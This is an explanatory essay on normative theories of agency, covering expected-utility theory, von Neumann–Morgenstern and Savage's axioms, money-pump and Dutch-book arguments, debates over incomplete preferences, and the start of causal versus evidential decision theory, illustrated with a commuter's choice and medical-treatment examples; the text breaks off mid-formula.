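# Normative theories of agency: decision theory, selection theorems and rationality as accounts of how agents should act

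## What makes a theory of agency normative

A normative theory of agency describes how an agent should choose, or what an agent must be like to choose well, while a descriptive theory describes how actual agents work, well or badly. Decision theory, the best-known normative theory, starts from mutually consistent preferences and derives what someone who holds them should do. Two other bodies of work bear on the same question: selection theorems, which concern the kinds of agent that a process such as evolution, a market or machine training will favour, and theories of bounded rationality, which deal with agents that have limited time, memory and information.

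The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines an agent as an entity, usually an individual person, that can deliberate and act. AI safety researchers often also apply the word to bacteria, markets and neural networks.

### The parts of a decision

Suppose Nora has a job interview across a river and can either drive over the bridge or take the train. These two options are her acts. The states are the ways the world might be, which here means that the bridge is clear or jammed. Each act leads to an outcome in each state. Driving gets her there early if the bridge is clear but makes her miss the interview if it is jammed. The train gets her there on time but rushed in either state.

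A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely Nora thinks a state is. A utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to her. Her decision might look like this:

| | Bridge clear (probability 0.8) | Bridge jammed (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | early: 10 | misses the interview: 0 |
| Train | on time, rushed: 7 | on time, rushed: 7 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. Driving has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the train has 7. If Nora should maximise expected utility, she should drive, but she should switch to the train if the chance of a jam rises above 0.3.

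The numbers in the table depend on Nora's world model, which is whatever in her lets her predict the results of her acts. From her kitchen table she can see rain but not the bridge, and she infers a jam because she knows that the bridge jams on wet mornings. The jam is a latent variable, meaning one that an agent infers and never directly observes. Most of what a world model contains is latent. John Wentworth observes in *The Pointers Problem* that people's models of the world contain trees, rocks and cars, all of which they infer from raw light and sound.

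"Jammed" is also an abstraction, a description that treats many different arrangements of cars and lorries as the same. Nora's two states form a partition, a division of the possible states into groups that do not overlap, and her choice can depend on how she divides them. If the chance of a jam is 0.35, driving has an expected utility of 6.5, and the train is better. But if half of all jams are slow crawls that would still get her there at one minute to nine, an outcome with a utility of 6, then a table with three states gives driving 0.65 × 10 + 0.175 × 6 + 0.175 × 0 = 7.55, and driving is better. Nora could also correct the two-state table by giving "jammed" a utility of 3, the average of 6 and 0, but she needs the finer description to know that 3 is the right number.

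The rule of maximising expected utility doesn't settle which table she should have drawn up. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, list what the standard picture of a decision presupposes: an identified agent with a ready-made set of alternatives, consequences that the agent can foresee and rank by stable objectives, relevant information to collect, and a partition of the possible states that leaves no room for surprises. The agent has to supply that partition before applying the rule.

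### How people choose, how they should, and how to help them

In their chapter, Bell and colleagues add a third category, prescriptive analysis, to the old distinction between "ought" and "is". Descriptive analysis concerns how and why people think and act as they do. Normative analysis concerns how idealised, rational, super-intelligent people should think and act, and it leaves out the anxieties, shifting values and short attention spans of real people. Prescriptive analysis concerns how to help real people choose better. The chapter recounts a medical experiment by McNeil and colleagues in which the normative and prescriptive differ, though some authors use the two terms interchangeably.

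McNeil's team asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 live through it, 70 are alive after one year and 38 after five. Of 100 people who have treatment B, all live through it, 79 are alive after one year and 26 after five. Some subjects read the figures in this form, while others read them as deaths, such as 10 of 100 dying during treatment A. Of those who read about survival, 37% preferred B, compared with 61% of those who read about deaths.

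A descriptive theory of choice has to explain the gap between the two groups' choices. On the usual normative view, there should be no gap, because both groups had the same information. But that does little to help a patient choose a treatment. When the experimenters showed people that their answers were inconsistent, most were inclined to change one but did not know which.

For the prescriptive side, Bell and colleagues imagine an adviser helping a Ms Jones with the same choice. The adviser pictures an urn of 100 balls. Each ball carries two labels, one for what happens to Jones under A and one for what happens under B, in the proportions that the medical figures give. The labels can be matched so that 78 balls carry the same result twice. The adviser removes these balls because they cannot affect the choice. On the remaining 22, A means death during treatment on 10 balls and survival beyond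 five years on 12. B means survival for between one and five years on 21 balls and death within the first year on one. The adviser then makes A slightly worse, with 11 balls for each of its two outcomes, and B slightly better, with all 22 balls at one to five years. If Jones would give up a certain one to five years for an even chance of death during treatment or survival beyond five years, she prefers the worsened A to the improved B, and so she should prefer the original A to the original B.

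Each step uses a normative principle, but the procedure as a whole is practical help, and Bell and colleagues question it almost immediately after presenting it. Jones might ask whether, after choosing A and drawing her ball, she would learn what B would have given her. If knowing that would torment her, the simplified problem omits something she cares about.

Bell and colleagues judge a descriptive model by how well it fits the choices people make, a normative model by whether it is an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model by whether it helps people decide better. An argument against a normative model need not count against a descriptive one. Likewise, the fact that people choose A or B depending on the wording is no objection to a theory on which the wording should make no difference.

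The line between normative and descriptive theories still blurs in practice, and economics is the chapter's main example. Economists model people as maximisers of expected utility, although hardly anyone behaves so coherently. The defence is that if behaviour strayed too far from the model, a few individuals would exploit the others' mistakes, and learning and adaptation would bring the economy to the equilibrium the model predicts. An account of how people should choose thus becomes a prediction of how they will. Selection theorems rest on a similar idea.

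### Three jobs for decision theory

Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* traces philosophers' interest in the subject to two separate lines of thought, one about how a person ought to act and the other about what action is and what it reveals about the mind of the person acting. In his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gives decision theory three roles: guiding an agent's own action, assessing whether she chose as she should, and explaining or predicting what she does. He argues that no single version of the theory can fill all three.

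His reasons come from questions that the mathematics leaves open, one of which is what utility measures. If it measures only what Nora prefers, the theory can require her preferences to be consistent, but it gives an outside judge little basis for assessing her choices in a situation she has never met. If utility measures how good the outcomes really are, the judge has a standard, but Nora cannot use it, because she has access to what is good only through her own beliefs. If the job across the river would make her miserable, a judge who knows this can fault her for going, but she cannot reason from it unless she believes it.

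Another open question is when two outcomes count as different. A theorist has to treat "90 live" and "10 die" as different options to explain why McNeil's subjects responded to them differently, but as the same option to assess whether those responses were rational. The philosopher John Broome proposed that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Bermúdez replies that nobody can apply this rule without already knowing which preferences are rational, which the theory was supposed to determine.

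Choice over time raises a similar problem. Someone may want to spend an evening in a bar without drinking, but know that she will want to drink once she is there. She can stay at home, or she can go and hold herself to her plan. An agent has only her present preferences to guide her decision, while those who assess or predict her behaviour treat her as one person throughout the evening.

Bermúdez goes further, concluding that no version of decision theory can fill even one of the roles, because the roles depend on one another. On his view, the axioms have authority over our beliefs and desires only because we deliberate with those beliefs and desires, so a theory that cannot guide action cannot be a standard for assessing it either. Buchak finds the first conclusion mostly convincing but doubts the second. She points out that in the middle of the book, assessment covers things the agent cannot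 use decision theory to deliberate about, including how the agent set up the problem. The authority of assessment can therefore hardly come from deliberation alone. Her objection looks right, so either a theory can be normative without being a useful guide, or assessment should cover only what the agent does with the facts available to her.

On the second option, formulating a problem badly is a different kind of failing from decision-theoretic irrationality. Nora's two-state table is an example. If she lumps crawls together with standstills and then maximises expected utility correctly, she violates no requirement of decision theory in the narrower sense, and her mistake falls under a different theory.

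### A loose grouping, and a quarrel over who belongs in it

The phrase "normative theory of agency", as a label for decision theory, selection theorems and rationality together, comes from an informal exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where much theoretical work on AI safety first appears. It is not the name of an established discipline. One participant used the phrase in passing during a discussion of whether human values depend on history. When another, who had never seen it before, asked what it meant, the first gave that list and described the three as studies of how agents should act. The exchange probably dates from autumn 2021 or later, because *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) set out the research programme of that name only in late September. The first participant also remarked that such theories usually take no account of abstractions, including those that group things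 by their effects and those that follow rules people have agreed on, such as the ownership of a house.

Two years earlier, in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (2019), Wentworth had divided this group by separating two reasons for wanting a theory of agency, which lead to different mathematics. Someone who wants to build an ideal agent needs an existence proof, which means finding one design that has a given set of desirable properties. These properties should be as strong as possible, even if most agents lack them. Someone who wants to understand existing agents needs to prove that anything with certain realistic properties must have a certain form. These properties can be weak, as long as real agents have them. Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method for forming sane beliefs about logical statements with finite resources. He considers it a major advance in design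 but little help in describing a bacterium or a cat. He writes that his own interest began with organisms, neural networks and markets, so the theory he wants is one of existing agents.

Matt MacDermott's *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023) draws much the same distinction, using the older terms. Normative work aims to find out how to build an ideal agent in principle, and MacDermott counts decision theory and logical induction as examples. Descriptive work studies the agents "we run into in the wild". At its most ambitious, it would let a researcher work out from the weights of a neural network, or from a cellular model of a squirrel, what goals and world model the system has, if any. His leading example is Wentworth's research on the foundations of agent models. In the comments, MacDermott compares normative work to writing a perfect chess program and descriptive work to summarising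 how an arbitrary program plays, which one could attempt without knowing the rules of chess. A commenter, DragonGod, suspected that the normative branch was largely a mistake and preferred models of intelligent systems in general, since some of these are not well described as agents.

So the place of selection theorems was disputed from the start. The LessWrong exchange groups them with decision theory as an account of how agents should act, but in Wentworth's and MacDermott's view they belong with the study of how agents are. The same mathematics can support both readings. Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap to something she prefers. She can end up with what she started with and less money. A decision theorist concludes that she should not have such preferences, while someone who studies selection concludes that traders like her go bankrupt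 and that few of them will be left in an old market. Deriving the first conclusion from the second requires a further premise, that an agent ought to be of the kind that lasts.

### Where the "should" might come from

That premise is one of several that might give a normative theory its force. Decision theorists have mostly relied on consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the result a minimal account of rationality, one that concerns how an agent's beliefs and desires fit together and sets aside which desires are appropriate. The usual argument for such norms, as Jesse Clifton and a co-author describe it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that anyone who breaks them is disposed to act in ways that guarantee a worse result than she could have had. This argument defends consistency partly by appealing to how well the agent's actions turn out.

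Success can also be the only standard. An agent should then have the traits of agents that do well at the given task, in the given market or under the given training process, and consistent preferences matter only so far as they help it do well. Reading a selection theorem as advice requires this sense of "should".

The remaining candidate is the best use of limited resources. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, held that people facing complex problems satisfice, meaning that they set a level of aspiration and search for an option that meets it. Bell and colleagues note that a normative theorist can try to fit satisficing into expected utility by counting time and effort as drawbacks, but that the calculation may then be so complicated that an adviser does better to recommend satisficing outright. Nora has to leave the house by eight whichever way she travels, so time she spends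 refining the probability of a traffic jam comes out of the time she has to get to the interview.

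## From consistent preferences to expected utility

Nora's table gives an early arrival a utility of 10, a rushed arrival 7 and a missed interview 0. The advice depends on these numbers. If a rushed arrival had a utility of 8.5, the train would have been the better choice. A normative theory therefore has to explain where the numbers come from, and the usual explanation starts from preferences alone. If a person's preferences fit together in certain ways, they determine a set of utilities, and the person chooses as if maximising the average of those utilities. A theorem that proves this is called a representation theorem.

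A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choice under uncertainty. Nora prefers being early to being rushed, and being rushed to missing the interview. Utilities of 10, 1 and 0 fit that ranking, but so do 10, 7 and 0. Suppose the train would get her there rushed, while driving would get her there early unless a jam made her miss the interview. If the chance of a jam is one half, driving has an expected utility of 5, which is higher than the train's if being rushed is worth 1 but lower if it is worth 7.

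In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure the distances between outcomes, as Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. Suppose Nora can choose between arriving rushed for certain and a lottery that gets her there early with probability *p* and otherwise makes her miss the interview. She will take the lottery if *p* is close to 1 and refuse it if *p* is close to 0. At some value in between, she will be indifferent. If that value is 0.7, a rushed arrival lies seven tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so its utility is 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is also why she should switch to the train once the chance of a jam passes 0.3.

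The ends of the scale are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who places Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in preference. Utilities of 0, ¾ and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5. In general, if *u* fits an agent's preferences, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. We therefore can't use these numbers to compare two people. Two travellers may have exactly the same preferences, including those over lotteries, even if one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad option.

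### The four axioms

X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. She strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. She is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y, if both hold. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise. The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem apply to all lotteries, including those with only one possible outcome.

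| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | The agent can compare any two options. |
| Transitivity | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | Her comparisons form a consistent order. |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z for some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 | No outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. |
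| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1 | Whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to which is better. |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that she likes X at least as much as Y if and only if the expected utility of X under *u* is at least as high as that of Y.

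The version of Nora's drive in which half of all jams are slow crawls shows how the proof works. Driving gets her there early with probability 0.65, at one minute to nine with probability 0.175, and not at all with probability 0.175. By continuity, there is a lottery between arriving early and missing the interview that she likes exactly as much as arriving at one minute to nine. Since arriving then has a utility of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the lottery gives her a 0.6 chance of being early. By independence, she can replace that arrival with the lottery without making driving better or worse. Driving is then as good as a single lottery with a 0.65 + 0.175 × 0.6 = 0.755 chance of being early, while the train is as good as one with a 0.7 chance. She prefers the higher chance of the best outcome, so she drives. Multiplying the two chances by 10 gives the expected utilities of 7.55 and 7.

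The mathematics is not in dispute, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a version of the proof that a computer can check. The axioms, however, are disputed. Many people say they would refuse a gamble between winning $10 and dying, however small the chance of death, which contradicts continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, accepting a tiny chance of being killed by a car.

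The economist Maurice Allais raised a better-known difficulty for independence in 1953. One ticket is drawn from 100. A person can have $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. A second choice has the same options, except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either one. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Independence forbids this because, within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options. People who switch often say they did not want to risk getting nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in that.

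The theorem doesn't require Nora to multiply probabilities by utilities, or to have any numbers in her head. She could choose by habit or gut feeling, and as long as her preferences satisfied the axioms, a theorist could describe her as maximising expected utility. On this construction, the utilities summarise her preferences, so it is a mistake to say she prefers driving because it has the higher expected utility.

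The theorem also does not establish whether her preferences serve her well. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that there are many ways to be consistent, surely not all of which amount to pursuing one's own true ends. Someone who mistook each of her interests for its opposite could still satisfy all four axioms.

### Getting the probabilities from preferences as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, but nobody tells Nora how likely a jam is. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage removed this assumption. His agent has preferences over acts, and each act assigns an outcome to every state. Savage derived both a utility function and a probability function from these preferences.

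We can infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences between bets. Suppose Nora can choose between a bet that pays £50 if the bridge jams and one that pays £50 if a fair draw from tickets numbered 1 to 100 gives a number from 1 to 20. If she prefers the bet on the draw, she must think a jam is less than 20% likely. If she is indifferent, her probability for a jam is 0.2, the figure in her table.

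This works only if the bets isolate her beliefs, which several of Savage's axioms ensure. The sum at stake must not affect which event she would rather bet on, and a prize must be worth the same to her in every state. If a jam would leave Nora needing £50 for a water taxi, she might bet on a jam without thinking it likely. Under the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence, when comparing two acts she can ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. Together with completeness, transitivity and some more technical conditions, these axioms yield exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is fixed except for its scale.

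Savage's theory requires the agent to have preferences over a great many acts, some of them impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids such acts by assigning both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions. Savage also conceded that any real decision table describes only a simplified "small world".

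Defining belief through preference is also open to doubt. A person could think one event more likely than another but irrationally fail to bet on it. Savage's definition would then attribute the wrong belief to her.

### Money pumps

Neither theorem gives anyone a reason to obey the axioms. A person who doesn't care about transitivity learns only that no utility function fits her preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply the reason. Suppose the earlier trader, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, starts with A and pays 1 for each swap to something she prefers. After swapping to C, then B, then A, she has what she started with and is 3 poorer.

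| Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 |
| C | B | 2 |
| B | A | 3 |

After three swaps she holds A again and is 3 poorer, and she still prefers C to A, so the trading can go on.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of why someone might have such preferences. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. A candidate might think each promotion worth a $500 cut in salary, but think $1,000 too much to give up for two promotions. A corrupt dean charges the candidate $20 for each of three swaps, so the candidate ends up with the original position and $60 less.

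An agent who knows about all the offers in advance can avoid being exploited. She can see that once she has B she will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. She would rather stop at C, having paid 1 for something she prefers to A.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The exploiter first asks the agent to pay 1 to keep A and end their dealings. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A, both for free. She reasons backwards from the last offer. She would accept C, because she prefers it to A. The offer of B is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So the first offer is a choice between A less 1 and B. If she prefers A to B by more than 1, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

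Her payment is sensible given what she knows she would do later, but Gustafsson objects to the preferences that make it sensible. His premise is that rationality cannot depend on luck. If preferences would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational even if she never meets an exploiter. He does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to harm anyone, and whether markets or evolution in fact eliminate exploitable agents is a separate question.

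The agent might protest that "A, when I could have kept A for nothing" is a different outcome from A, and one she dislikes. But if she may divide outcomes as finely as she likes, she can excuse any sequence of choices. Gustafsson answers by treating two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. This rule is close to Broome's, and Bermúdez's charge of circularity applies to it too.

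Gustafsson also constructs pumps for transitivity and independence, though for continuity he finds only something that is "almost" a money pump. Adam Elga and Johan Gustafsson (2026) extend the method in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* to people who treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on a coin she knows is fair than on one of unknown bias, whichever side she bets on. No single probability function fits her preferences, because it would have to make each side of the unknown coin less than 50% likely. Elga and Gustafsson argue that such people can also be exploited under very general conditions.

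### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

A Dutch book is the equivalent of a money pump for beliefs. Suppose Nora's probability is 0.6 that the bridge will jam and also 0.6 that it will not. She therefore considers 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the bridge jams, and for another that pays £1 if it does not. She buys both for £1.20, gets £1 back whatever happens and loses 20p. A bookmaker can do this to anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and to nobody else. A similar argument applies to learning. An agent who sees new evidence should adopt the probabilities she previously assigned conditional on that evidence. If she plans to update in any other way, a series of bets can guarantee her a loss.

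A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation, and one policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probability to every circumstance.

Suppose Nora could also take a ferry, with a utility of 8 if the bridge is clear and 1 if it is jammed. Driving scores 10 and 0, and the train scores 7 in both states, so neither dominates the ferry. But tossing a coin to decide between driving and the train scores 8.5 and 3.5 on average, which is better than the ferry in both states. No probability of a jam makes the ferry the best choice, because it beats driving only if that probability is above 2/3 and beats the train only if it is below 1/7. An option that is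 not dominated by any other option, or by a random choice among them, would be best for at least one probability.

Writers on AI safety have often cited these results as "coherence theorems". They claim that any agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser will follow dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies and so will be maximisers. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that none of the cited results supports this claim. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's refers to dominated strategies. Dutch books constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, as the ferry example did by giving each outcome a single number. Money-pump arguments come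 closest, but they depend on substantive assumptions that one can reject.

That seems right about the theorems. How much it matters depends on whether the assumptions behind the money pumps hold, and the assumption used for completeness is the most doubtful.

### Options that an agent cannot compare

*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The axiom looks harmless when the options are two investment portfolios, but much less so when the choice is between making two more people literate and letting two more people live to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia.

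Some economists regard preferences as nothing more than dispositions to choose, which makes completeness automatic, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Thornley replies that there are two ways to have no strict preference, and that we can tell them apart by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains a dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. She has a preferential gap rather than indifference, and completeness rules out such gaps.

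In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify the exact conditions under which a test of this kind reveals incomplete preferences. They conclude that the test need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the way developers collect preference data to align AI systems with human values can hide gaps in people's preferences. The people supplying the data generally must pick one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable. A fully rational person forced to rank incomparable things can therefore appear to make mistakes.

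A weaker form of the result holds without completeness. Robert Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) that dropping the axiom from a standard set replaces the single expected-utility function with a convex set of them. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. The woman with the egg and the album might have one function that gives more weight to money and another that gives more weight to memories. Both rank the egg plus a dollar above the egg, but they disagree about whether the egg ranks above the album.

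Such an agent seems easy to exploit. Let A+ be the egg with a dollar, A the egg alone and B the album. She prefers A+ to A and can compare neither with B. Starting with A+, she has no objection to swapping it for B, and then none to swapping B for A. If she makes both swaps, she has lost a dollar for nothing.

Wentworth once thought that agents with gaps in their preferences were not vulnerable to this. His example was an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. By 2023 he had changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. The pizza agent never makes a pair of swaps that leaves it worse off, but it also forgoes gains. It would refuse to swap anchovy for mushroom even if it knew that someone was about to offer a better anchovy pizza in exchange for the mushroom.

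### Can anyone force such an agent to lose?

An agent with gaps can also protect itself without refusing to trade. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has given up A+ for B, it then refuses A. It can still trade A for B on the way to A+, because the policy allows swaps between incomparable options.

The policy would have a drawback if it sometimes made the agent act against its own preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Suppose also that it prefers X to Y, so the policy requires Z, but that it prefers Y to Z. Then, by transitivity, it prefers X to Z as well. Turning down X could only have led to something worse, and an agent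 that foresaw this would have kept X.

Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump has another weakness. It allows the loss but doesn't force it, since the agent could just as well stop at B. He therefore builds a pump that he thinks forces an agent with gaps to pay. The agent starts with the egg and receives the following offers in order, each one only if she has refused those before it. If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg and pays nothing.

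| Offer | If she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to end the dealings | egg, $1 poorer |
| 2. Pay $2 to end the dealings | egg, $2 poorer |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album | album |
| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | album, $1 poorer |

At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might do either. If she refuses offer 3, she could therefore end up with the album but $1 poorer, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to the album. So she would accept offer 3 as a precaution. This makes offer 2 a choice between the egg at a cost of $2 and the album, and again she might do either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her $2, and it could not lead to anything she prefers to paying $1, so she pays the $1 as a precaution.

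An agent that follows Thornley's policy does not have to pay. Once she has refused the album at offer 3, she will not pay $1 for it. Once she has refused to pay $1 for the egg, she will not pay $2 for it. So if she refuses offer 1, she can end up only with the egg or the album, and she loses nothing.

Gustafsson rules out this escape with a principle he calls decision-tree separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still open to the agent. If she can no longer have the egg for free, the fact that she once could have is no reason to avoid a worse version of it now.

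Even on that principle, the agent may follow the policy. Wherever the policy settles a choice, her preferences permit either option, and she takes the one it recommends. Gustafsson argues that even an agent who is certain she will break ties safely still needs the precaution. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, knowing that someone will then offer her the egg in exchange for the album and $1. If she accepted that offer too, the two swaps together would be irrational. The later swap would not be irrational by itself, because the egg without the charge is no longer available and she has no preference between the remaining options. So the earlier swap would have to be irrational. Since whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the agent actually does later, the earlier swap is irrational even if she keeps the album.

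It is hard to accept that an agent should be faulted for exchanging an egg for an album, a swap she has no objection to, because of a later offer she is certain to refuse. Anyone who finds that verdict implausible has good reason to reject one of the premises, and separability is the natural candidate.

Thornley points out that philosophers use money pumps to show that rationality requires the axioms, while AI safety researchers use them to predict what advanced systems will be like. Gustafsson might be right that an ideally rational agent has no gaps in its preferences, but the prediction would still fail if an agent with gaps can follow a policy that keeps it from losing anything.

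Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the policy into a general rule. Under this rule, the agent considers all the plans open to it, discards those that are worse than another, and picks any of the rest, as long as no other plan was better at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule is never forced to accept a sure loss and never accepts one by accident, even when chance events affect the outcome. The proofs cover agents that reason backwards from their predicted choices and, under an extra condition on the probabilities, agents that pick the plan that looks best at each step.

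Petersen's rule doesn't require transitivity either. It is enough that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Preferences that meet this condition can be extended to complete and transitive ones, which is roughly what Jeffrey thought rationality required. On his view, people may leave gaps in their preferences as long as they could fill them in consistently.

The agent might still fill in the gaps in its preferences merely by acting. After giving up the egg for the album and then refusing the egg at a cost of $1, it behaves like an agent that ranks the album higher. Petersen and Eric Chen answer with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to go to the water. Petersen proves that, for agents that don't foresee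 which choices they will face, some sets of options stay incomparable however many choices come up. Someone who watched a single run could still describe the agent with one utility function, because the gap shows only in the other choices it was free to make.

Even Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, concede that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cycles, though they also cite a newer argument of Gustafsson's for completeness. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so rejecting completeness undermines them too. The argument against strict cycles does not assume completeness, so it still applies to an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even if some of its other preferences are incomplete.

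### Arguments about gaps that need no exploiter

In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use two principles about risk to argue against incompleteness in moral value and in what is good for a person. Under the first, negative dominance, one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Under the second, a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, these principles rule out incompleteness, because incompleteness would allow a lottery to improve people's prospects even though none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the alternative.

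The argument depends on negative dominance, and Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample to the corresponding principle for preferences. One job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. Another pays either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, depending on a coin toss. Someone might be unable to rank the first job against either possible version of the second. She could still sensibly prefer it to the gamble, which on average offers less pay ($150,000) and less holiday (30 days). So Gustafsson, the leading defender of the money pump for completeness, rejects a premise of another argument for completeness, at least assuming that gaps in preferences are permissible.

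Their own case concerns a person who cannot rank a career in law against one in poetry. Consider two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | lawyer | poet |
| Sweetened | poet, plus $1 | lawyer, plus $1 |

However the coin lands, she will not prefer what the sweetened gamble gives her to what the plain one would have given her, so it seems permissible for her to have no preference between the gambles. Yet the sweetened gamble offers the same chances of the same careers, each with an extra dollar. Francis and Gustafsson add a third gamble, which makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than this one whichever way the coin lands. The third gamble differs from the plain one only in which side of the coin goes with which career, and they argue that she should be indifferent to that. By transitivity, she should prefer the sweetened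 gamble to the plain one.

This reasoning depends on the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence. Harvey Lederman proves that if an agent has preference gaps over a rich enough range of options, negative dominance conflicts with independence. Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance. Lederman shows that a consistent theory can instead keep negative dominance and give up independence. Someone who rejects completeness therefore can't keep the other three axioms, including independence, unless she is also willing to prefer one lottery to another when she prefers none of its outcomes to any outcome of the other.

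## Causal, evidential and policy-based decision rules

Nora's table gave a jam the same probability, 0.2, whether she drove or took the train. That is reasonable, since one more car hardly affects a bridge, but in many decisions the act makes a difference to the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass his exam, and also wasted effort if he is going to fail. He has overlooked that studying makes him more likely to pass. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar case with numbers:

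| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | utility 1 (probability 0.9) | utility −8 (probability 0.1) |
| Don't study | utility 5 (probability 0.2) | utility −2 (probability 0.8) |

Not studying has the higher utility in both columns. But the probabilities differ between the rows, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6.

To apply the rule of maximising expected utility, then, we need the probability of each state *if* the agent performs the act, and philosophers disagree about what that "if" means. Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability P(*S* | *A*), which is how likely state *S* is given the news that the agent does *A*. Causal decision theory uses the probability that *S* would hold if she did *A*, so a state's probability changes only if the act would help to bring it about. Writing *u*(*A*, *S*)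 for the utility of doing *A* in state *S*, and adding up over all the states:

- evidential expected utility of *A* = Σ P(*S* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)
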